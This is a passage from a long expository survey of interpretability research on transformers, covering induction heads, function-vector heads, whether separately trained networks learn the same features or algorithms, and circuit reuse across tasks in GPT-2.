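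High scores are easy to interpret, but the number of induction heads counted in a model depends on the cut-off researchers choose. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) sets the cut-off at a bend in the curve of ranked scores, then adjusts it to include every head above 0.3 and none below 0.1.

A head can also attend to the right token without copying it. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores in their models with more than 16 layers. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them, got worse results with a measure that used only attention.

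You also can't tell from a high score how the head finds the right token. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second method in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In this method, the earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position, and the later head shifts that position forward by one. The two methods use different weights but can get the same score.

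Finally, random tokens are unlike a model's normal input, so tests that use them may not reflect how heads behave on ordinary text. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found that prefix-matching scores had a similar distribution across heads on random sequences and on well-formed prompts. This shows that the heads still match prefixes on normal input, but they may also do other things there.

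### The 2022 case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might carry out most in-context learning in transformers of any size, though they described their evidence as preliminary and indirect. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to improve its later predictions, with no change to its weights. They measured it as the difference in average loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

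"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 transformers at many points during training. Most had between one and six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and six larger ones ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In all the models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between token positions 50 and 500 grew abruptly early in training, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, which means that the typical probability of the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot feed the output of one head into another, showed no abrupt change and formed no induction heads.

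The models' predictions also changed as one would expect. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became much better at completing a repeated "Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two changes can happen together because of a third, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction is only one of several new abilities. To test the link, they changed the architecture so that one head could do the work of two. A head normally compares the current token with a key, a vector k_j calculated from the token at each position j. In the modified models, the head uses a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

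new key at j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms in large models, which have many more heads to combine.

The most direct evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from ablations. The paper removes the output of one head at a time and finds that almost all in-context learning in the small attention-only models seems to come from induction heads. Oddly, for most other heads, removal raised the in-context learning score. The paper suggests that damage to a model's ordinary predictions leaves more for the context to supply, so the score can rise even when the model gets worse.

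They did not run ablations on the large models because of the computing cost, and their own grades for the evidence reflect this:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

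Even if induction heads explained the whole score, they would leave most of what large models learn unexplained. After the abrupt change, the score is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the model with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, and subtracting the loss at token 500 from the loss at token 50 cancels that early advantage.

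### Few-shot learning and function-vector heads

Many researchers use "in-context learning" in a narrower sense, to mean few-shot learning. The prompt gives several worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the model has to answer a new case. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) argue in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* that induction heads are essential for few-shot learning too.

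The rival explanation involves function vectors, which Todd and colleagues (2023) describe in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Certain heads produce outputs that represent the task as a whole. Researchers can average those outputs over many prompts for one task, add the result to the model's activations, and get the model to perform the task without worked examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt to make its examples useless. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts for the task, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. For each model, they took the top 2% of heads on this measure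 and the top 2% on induction.

Induction heads and function-vector heads did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five. But function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score. A researcher who removes the top tenth of heads by that score will therefore also remove many function-vector heads, and may attribute their effect to induction.

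To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two removals had similar effects.

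The results were different for the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two measures capture different abilities, and that much of the earlier disagreement came from treating them as the same.

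I think they are right about few-shot accuracy.

For a task such as naming capitals, the answer usually appears nowhere in the prompt, so literal copying could not supply it. A function vector can represent the task, but the capitals have to be stored somewhere in the weights. The experiment is less conclusive about heads that score highly on both measures. It leaves these heads in place when removing induction heads, so it doesn't show which of their two behaviours the model relies on.

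Ablation can also understate what a head does. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that when researchers remove a single head, later parts of the model often compensate, though imperfectly and unevenly.

The two kinds of head also seem to be related through training. In Pythia, a family of open models with published training snapshots, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads combine induction with something else, but think this is hard to reconcile with the importance of function-vector heads that have low induction scores. Todd and colleagues had already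 found some intermediate heads, which attended in an induction-like pattern on few-shot prompts but not on random repeated tokens.

The relative importance of induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on the architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in models that gain layers during training and in looped models, which apply the same layers several times. Removing larger numbers of induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in these models than in an ordinary transformer. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three architectures.

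### How closely a short rule describes the heads

If induction heads follow a short rule, researchers should be able to replace part of a head with that rule without hurting the model's performance much. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported such a test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer attention-only transformers, his team replaced a head's attention scores with an idealized pattern and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head.

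Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. Replacing the induction head's attention with a rule that covers the first token and exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. A few lines of description can therefore replace about three quarters of what the induction head's attention contributes. The experiment left the output-value matrix unchanged, which holds about half of the head's weights.

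Chan and colleagues applied a stricter test in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. They replaced the activations that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, then measured how much of the model's performance remained. According to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of notes on the work, the simple account of induction recovered only 35%. A revised account, in which the head compares three consecutive tokens instead of one, recovered 86%. The measure can go below zero or above 100%, so these percentages are not true shares. The improvement shows that the details missing from the simple account matter, and adding each one makes the description longer.

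Some of the missing detail may come from the softness of attention. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit whose attention is not perfectly sharp can blend evidence from exact and partial matches, much as older language models smoothed their word counts. In the limit of perfectly sharp attention, the circuit only counts what followed earlier matches. The blending rule is still short, but using it to describe a particular head also requires stating how sharp that head's attention is.

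### How much of a model the heads account for

Induction heads formed in every model with at least two layers that Olsson and colleagues trained, and in all eight small models in *Reading Without a Reader*. But they could be present in every model and still make up very little of each one.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, using a cut-off of 0.3. The largest Pythia model that Yin and Steinhardt studied has 6.9 billion parameters and 1,024 heads, so the top 2% is about 20 heads. Each head has four matrices of 4,096 by 128 weights, or about 2.1 million weights, so the 20 heads hold about 42 million, or 0.6% of the model. If each also had its own previous-token head, the two sets together would hold 1.2%. Even compressing all these heads to nothing would therefore shorten the list of weights by little more than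 1%.

Attention also makes up a minority of a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues note that MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters and that many heads interact with them. Even copying random tokens depends on MLPs to some extent. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the best induction head from the smallest Pythia model lowered the model's copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. That MLP has about sixteen times as many weights as the head, so the head had a much larger effect per weight.

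The induction heads within one model may differ from each other. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) investigated why models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads, and found that some match long stretches of preceding text while others match short ones. Each head may also carry its information in different directions in the activations, which a description has to specify. The heads share a motif, but nobody has shown that their weights are related by a transformation as simple as the rotation that relates curve detectors.

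Some induction heads are redundant, though. *Copy-Paste Language Models* gives models a dedicated component for copying. These models had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but copied random sequences better, especially over long distances. As with convolution, designers replaced several learned parts with one built-in part. The saving is much smaller than with convolution because induction heads were already a small part of the model.

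Induction heads can do more on ordinary text than the test on random tokens measures. In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues found one that helps with translation. As the model writes a French sentence, the head attends to the English word to be translated next. Another head handled lines such as "June grape" and "blue pear", each followed by a number that identified its combination of categories, such as month and fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines with the same combination. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens, but they are hand-picked examples.

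Some induction heads seem to match a token with similar earlier tokens, not just identical ones, so one mechanism covers more behaviour. This also makes the full description longer, because it has to specify what counts as similar. The knowledge that a French word corresponds to an English one, or that grapes and pears are both fruit, probably comes from the weights of earlier layers.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* estimates that at least 90% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles. If this is also true of induction heads in larger models, the induction rule explains only part of what their weights do, and the 0.6% estimate of its coverage is too high.

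## Whether separately trained networks learn the same parts

Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every model they trained with two or more layers. If most parts recur as reliably, researchers can study a part in one network and recognise it in the next. But two networks can have "the same part" in several senses. They might have neurons that fire on the same inputs, or carry out the same algorithm with neurons that don't correspond. The evidence that separately trained networks learn the same parts looks much stronger in some of these senses than in others.

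### How to test for a match

Researchers first choose whether to match neurons, features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or whole algorithms. To measure similarity, they usually run both networks on the same images or texts and correlate the neurons' activations. They count a pair as a match if the correlation exceeds some threshold, which is always partly arbitrary. Comparing the weights directly doesn't work, because neuron 12 in one network has no special relation to neuron 12 in another, and the two neurons' weights apply to different sets of inputs.

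Even unrelated neurons in two networks correlate to some extent, because both networks react to the same input and the best of thousands of candidates will match fairly well by chance. A match therefore has to be stronger than a baseline that uses the same input and searches as many candidates. The researcher should then check that the matched parts connect to each other in the same way in both networks, since two parts can respond alike but work differently, as induction heads can.

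The result also depends on how much the networks differ. The smallest change is a new seed, the number that determines a network's random starting weights. Changing the architecture or the training data is a harder test.

### Neurons in image networks

In 2020, Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen some low-level features form in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned against relying on correlation, because different features, such as a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies, would fire on many of the same photographs. To establish that different networks learn the same features, they wanted to find the same features across several layers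 of several networks, with the same pattern of weights connecting those features.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) measured how well neurons match across networks. They trained four networks based on AlexNet that differed only in their starting weights. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the test photographs correctly. Li and colleagues then correlated each neuron with every neuron in the same layer of another network. They paired each neuron with its most correlated partner, first allowing neurons to share a partner and then using each partner only once.

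In the first layer, the correlation between a neuron and its best partner ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so only some neurons had near-perfect counterparts. Average correlations were highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. The results hardly changed when Li and colleagues replaced correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

Where the two ways of pairing disagreed, the one-to-one pairs were often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same job. If one network has six neurons for faces and another has five, one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. They also predicted each neuron in one network from a few neurons in another. From this and other tests, they concluded that the networks share small subspaces (all the activation patterns made by mixing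 a few directions) but not the individual directions within them. Two networks could therefore represent the same information about faces but divide it among their neurons differently.

### Neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a larger test with a stricter baseline. They took five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their seed and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. For the baseline, they mixed the neurons in each layer at random and found the most strongly correlated mixture. They then calculated, as an average over the other four models,

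excess correlation = best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture

The random mixtures contain nearly the same information as the layer, so a high excess shows that the network has assigned that information to a particular neuron. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 4.2% in the small GPT-2.

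These few neurons seem to form a distinct group, since a neuron with a good match in one of the other models usually had a good match in all of them. Universal neurons also tend to have clear meanings. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, another in medical texts, and others on particular letters. They are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that detect a single thing. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and grow in number. More than 80% of them stay universal at later checkpoints, and removing them significantly worsens the models' predictions.

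Still, models with the same architecture and data should be the easiest to match, which is why Gurnee and colleagues chose them. Their finding that only 1–5% of neurons match is evidence against the idea that individual neurons recur, but much weaker evidence against the idea that features do. Because of superposition, two networks could learn exactly the same features but spread them over their neurons so differently that hardly any neurons match. To test whether features recur, researchers have to separate the features before comparing them.

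### Dictionaries that disagree about one network

Sparse autoencoders are meant to do this separation. Before comparing dictionaries from two networks, we should first check whether two dictionaries from the same network agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their seeds.

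Because both dictionaries describe the same activations, Paulo and Belrose could compare the directions of the features in each. They used the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. An autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for writing it back. For each kind of direction, they paired the features one to one using an algorithm that maximized the average cosine. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

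Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. When they trained nine, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the others. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,000 features each shared 30% of them.

The network was the same each time, so differences between networks cannot explain these results. If dictionaries from two different networks shared 42% of their features, that would not be evidence that the networks differed, because two dictionaries from one network may agree no better. Overlap between networks should therefore be compared with the overlap between dictionaries from one network, as a ceiling, and with the overlap expected by chance, as a floor.

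The ceiling depends on the autoencoder's settings. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less and that longer training increased agreement. An older type of autoencoder also gave more consistent features, and earlier studies using small dictionaries of that type had reported more than 90% agreement on GPT-2. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data from a layer of Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet even the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, so a dictionary can apparently become good at reconstruction long before its features stabilize.

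Agreement can also be misleadingly high. Paulo and Belrose learned that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They think this probably explains why another team matched features between neighbouring layers so well.

### Why the dictionaries disagree

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. On average, a feature from one dictionary reappeared in about 75% of the others, but many features reappeared in nearly every dictionary and a smaller group in almost none. The average is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, partly because the 2026 study used a different model and compared only the directions that write features back.

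The unstable features mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and mostly responded to superficial properties such as capital letters or fragments of words. To compensate for their lower activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

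The unstable features differed between dictionaries, but together they occupied nearly the same subspace each time. This can happen because different sets of axes can describe the same space. For example, axes running north and east can locate every point on a flat map, and so can the same axes turned by 30 degrees, though no axis in one pair matches an axis in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. When those features were confined to a few dimensions, the dictionaries recovered the right subspace but not the individual features.

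More training data cannot help in such a case. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries converge on the same features under four conditions. One condition is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features, apart from their order. This fails if several different sets of axes do equally well. The disagreement then reflects which set each autoencoder happened to learn, and the network itself may have no preferred set of axes there.

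This explanation accounts for much of the disagreement, but perhaps not all of it. Some features without a counterpart are readable. One in Paulo and Belrose's experiment detected abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. But readability is weak evidence that a feature is real, because Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, obtained plausible descriptions of features from transformers with random weights.

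Fewer studies have matched features between different models. Ghosh and colleagues report that Lan and colleagues found similar feature spaces across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that identified corresponding features in different architectures. The result from Lan and colleagues fits a finding that Li and colleagues made a decade earlier, that image networks share subspaces more reliably than the directions inside them.

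Even features that count as shared may be too different to make the description shorter. A cosine of 0.7 allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart, in which case one accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. That is close enough to conclude that the features are related, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. But a single copy stored for both would leave out the other half, which would have to be stored separately as an exception.

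### Networks that combine the elements of a group

Dictionaries are hard to judge because nobody knows a language model's true features. Small networks trained on group operations avoid this problem because the candidate features are known from mathematics. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, subject to a few conditions, such as that every combination can be undone. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, and the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group when combined by doing one rearrangement after another.

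Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for every finite group. It relies on representations, which assign each element a a matrix ρ(a) so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements. On a clock, ρ(a) can be the matrix for a rotation by the angle of hour a. The network

1. looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs,
2. multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab),
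3. gives each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹)), where tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c.

If c is the right answer, ρ(ab) and ρ(c⁻¹) multiply to give the identity matrix, which has the highest possible score. For a rotation by an angle θ, the score is 2 cos θ, which is greatest when θ is zero.

The researchers tested this account closely on a network trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Of its 128 hidden neurons, 119 worked with one representation, 7 worked with another and 2 were always off. When the researchers replaced the relevant part of the neurons' activations with exact matrix entries, the network's loss fell by 70%, which is strong evidence that they had found what the neurons compute.

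Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks with two architectures on seven groups, using four seeds for each combination. They concluded that all the networks used the algorithm, but with different representations. Across 50 seeds on the group of rearrangements of five objects, networks most often learned two representations, though some learned more, and which ones they learned also varied. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks follow common principles, and against strong universality, in which they learn the same features and circuits.

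The failure of strong universality adds very little to description length here. The rearrangements of five objects have six nontrivial representations, so six bits are enough to record which of them a network uses. The circuits in these networks differ mainly in which representations they use from this short list, so a description that includes the list needs only a few more bits for each network.

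### Clock, Pizza and a shared template

Networks can learn more than one algorithm even for addition on a clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Both algorithms they describe place the numbers around a circle. In the Clock algorithm, which other researchers had already found, the network adds the angles of the two inputs. This requires multiplication, which attention can provide. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two inputs and computes which slice of the circle that midpoint lies in. This requires only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily.

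The two algorithms give an answer c different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula makes the score depend on the distance between the inputs. If they lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet, and the score is close to zero for every answer. In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

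Zhong and colleagues changed which algorithm networks learned by changing the architecture. They mixed learned attention with constant attention in varying proportions, and as the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks seemed to fall between the two, and many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks met the strict test for circular embeddings, and at most 12% did at any greater depth. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of this task. That may hold for the settings researchers usually choose, but Zhong and colleagues deliberately tried a wide range.

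Researchers have also disputed the algorithm for rearrangements. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated Chughtai and colleagues' experiments on five and six objects and concluded instead that the networks sort elements into cosets, which are classes of elements that differ by a fixed kind of step. On a clock with six hours, for instance, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets. The two teams disagreed even though the networks have only about a hundred neurons and mathematicians understand the task completely. It is hard to say whether two networks learned the same algorithm when analysts can't agree on the algorithm in one.

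McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to reconcile these accounts. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the two cosets share only one number below 91.

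In their account, a neuron's input rises and falls like a wave as the numbers go around the clock, and the neuron is active only near the peaks. On a clock with 66 hours, a wave with 11 peaks has one at every sixth hour, so the peaks form an exact coset. On a clock with 67 hours, the peaks cannot form an exact coset, but the neuron is still active at hours near evenly spaced peaks. McCracken and colleagues call these hours an approximate coset. By combining neurons with several frequencies, the network rules out every answer except the right one.

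The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours. By their formula, five random frequencies on a clock with 59 hours give a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by at least a tenth of the maximum score. On a clock with 5,900 hours, nine are enough.

McCracken and colleagues tested this account on networks with one to four layers, including both Clock and Pizza designs. They replaced the neurons' inputs with simple waves fitted to them, and accuracy generally did not drop. The later layers of transformers needed some extra terms. A related study, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), proves that the Pizza algorithm's internal values trace out a flattened torus, the surface of a ring. It suggests that networks may learn either one universal shape or a flattened version of it.

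The template covers more networks because it leaves out more about each one. To reconstruct a particular network, someone would have to know whether it used Clock or Pizza, which frequencies it chose, and how it aligned the wave in each neuron. Some of these details take few bits to specify. A clock with 59 hours has 29 possible frequencies, so 17 bits are enough to name any five. But the description must give the alignment and strength for every neuron. McCracken and colleagues themselves tested only addition on a clock. Their claim that approximate cosets appear in networks trained on other groups is a conjecture, supported so far by the earlier work on rearrangements.

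### Whether recurrence supports Lillicrap and Kording

If a part forms in every network with a given recipe and training data, then it is caused by the recipe and data rather than the accidents of one training run. This is consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's recommendation to explain a network by the process that produced it. The switch between Clock and Pizza is a good example, because a change in the architecture changed the algorithm while the task stayed the same.

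Experiments that change only the seed hold both the recipe and the data fixed, so they can't separate the influence of one from that of the other. The comparison of image networks is more informative. Curve detectors form in several architectures, so no single architecture explains them. More likely causes are things these networks share, such as convolution and photographs full of curved edges. This is consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's view that the information in the weights comes from the world, but it means that the recipe without the data is a poor explanation of which parts a network has.

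One would also expect this recurrence if networks share an intermediate level of description. Lillicrap and Kording ask for a language for building networks directly. Such a language would need a vocabulary, and parts that many networks learn are natural candidates for it.

Both views can be right, because one is about how a part formed and the other is about how to describe the result. A salt crystal's shape depends on what was dissolved in the water and how the water evaporated, but we can still describe the crystal as a small block of atoms, repeated many times.

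The recipe for a network that adds on a clock consists of a short training program, a rule that generates the sums and a seed. It reproduces every weight, provided that the computer repeats its arithmetic exactly. A list of the network's parts is unlikely to be a shorter exact description. But researchers had the recipe from the beginning and still had to examine the trained networks to learn how they added. McCracken and colleagues can change the recipe, by adding a layer or letting the network learn how to encode its inputs, so that the network uses a handful of frequencies instead of all the possible ones, but they say they don't know why this works.

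These networks also learn in the kind of simple domain where Lillicrap and Kording expected us to succeed. Addition doesn't involve arbitrary facts about the world, such as that clowns often hold balloons. The results therefore show that a shared description can exist alongside a complete recipe, but not that one exists for a network trained on a large part of the world's text.

### What a shared catalogue shortens

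Suppose that K networks each take N bits to store, and that a catalogue contains parts which match a share u of the weights in every network. Each part appears once per network, and the exceptions add a share r. The catalogue takes uN bits, and we need it only once. The average length per network, relative to N, is then

average length = (1 − u) + u/K + r

For 100 networks with a fifth of their weights in the catalogue, the length is 80.2% plus the exceptions. For one network, K is 1 and the length is 100% plus the exceptions, so the catalogue saves nothing.

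Sharing the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues matched would shorten a joint description of several models very little. If 1.3% of the neurons recurred exactly in all five models, sharing them would remove about 1% of the neurons' weights. The real saving would be smaller because the matched neurons respond similarly but not identically. Each model also represents information along its own directions, so the description would need a translation between models before they could share weights.

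Features and algorithms may recur across networks much more than neurons do, so a catalogue of them could do more to shorten the description of a collection of networks. For a single network, an entry that occurs once shortens the description only if it replaces many weights with a short rule.

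## Whether different tasks use the same parts

When one network uses the same part for several tasks, there are no duplicate weights to remove, but the reuse affects how much a list of parts can explain. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out that if a model handled every task differently, having a circuit for each task would be no more useful than having the whole model.

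### Path patching on one prompt

To compare tasks, researchers first have to find out which heads a model uses for each. Merullo and colleagues explain the method with two prompts that both begin by saying that Matthew and Robert had fun at school. Prompt A continues "Robert gave a ring to", so the next word should be "Matthew". Prompt B continues "Matthew gave a ring to", so it should be "Robert".

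The simplest experiment runs the model on B but replaces one head's output with its output from A. If the model now leans towards "Matthew", the head affects the choice of name. But it may do so only by changing what later heads do. Path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*, isolates the effect of one head (the sender) on a later head or on the model's final output (the receiver):

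1. Run the model on A and save every activation.
2. Run it on B and save every activation.
3. Run it on B again with the sender's output from A. Hold the other heads at their values from B, and record how the receiver changes.
4. Run it on B once more with the receiver's changed value, and let everything after the receiver respond normally.

The effect of the path is the resulting change in

logit difference = logit(Matthew) − logit(Robert)

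where a logit is the score a model gives a word before it turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers average the effect over many prompts and repeat the procedure for every head. They start with the heads that act on the output, then look for the heads that influence those, and so on backwards. The MLPs keep working normally in step 3, so even a "direct" path between two heads can run through MLPs.

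### How GPT-2 picks the right name

Wang and colleagues used path patching on the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 heads, and found a circuit of 26 heads. In prompt A, the name "Robert" appears twice. At its second appearance, duplicate-token heads attend to the first one and pass on its position. Induction heads supply the same information by attending to the word after the first "Robert". At the final word, "to", inhibition heads use this information to reduce the mover heads' attention to "Robert". The mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Matthew" and raise its probability.

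Some separate evidence supports each step. On average, the three main mover heads put 59% of their attention on the correct name. When given other names, these heads copied them more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and its position, and the position affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the identity.

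The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced all the other heads with their average outputs. When they removed the three main mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Eight of the circuit's 26 heads are such backups. The researchers also searched for the most damaging combinations of heads and found some whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit probably leaves out something the model uses.

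### From names to coloured objects

Merullo and colleagues found the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They then traced a second task, Colored Objects. The prompt contains one worked example, followed by a description of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and a question about the pencil's colour.

The word "pencil" appears twice, as "Robert" did, and largely the same duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition. Many of the same mover heads then copy a colour instead of a name. The circuits differ in the middle, where the name task uses inhibition heads to reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated word, because it is the wrong answer. In Colored Objects, the repeated word leads to the right answer, and three content-gatherer heads pass the mover heads information about which object the question concerns. When the researchers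 blocked these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours. Blocking random heads in the same layers left it near 50%.

Three inhibition heads and one negative mover head, which lowers the score of the wrong name, appear only in the name circuit. Three content gatherers appear only in the other circuit. The two circuits share the remaining 25 of the 32 heads, or 78%.

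GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours on the table, but it chose correctly only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head.

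The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have reached 93.7% by itself. The negative mover head's part in the gain is unsurprising, since it lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. The researchers didn't change these heads directly, but the heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. These are the changes we would expect from the name circuit, so they are good evidence that the inhibition heads act on the mover heads in the same way in both tasks.

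### What the 78% means

The name circuit has 29 heads and the Colored Objects circuit has 28. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 29 × 28 / 384 = 2.1 heads, so the actual overlap of 25 is far above chance. This baseline is a little too low, because important heads may cluster in certain layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the heads behind lying with those behind agreeing with a user's mistakes, also uses a baseline that accounts for layers.

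The 78% figure covers a small part of GPT-2 Medium. The two circuits together involve 8% of its heads, which hold roughly 2% of its weights. Neither study patched the MLPs, so the figure doesn't show whether the two tasks use them in the same way. The MLPs matter, since the smallest GPT-2 could no longer do the name task when Wang and colleagues removed every MLP after the first layer.

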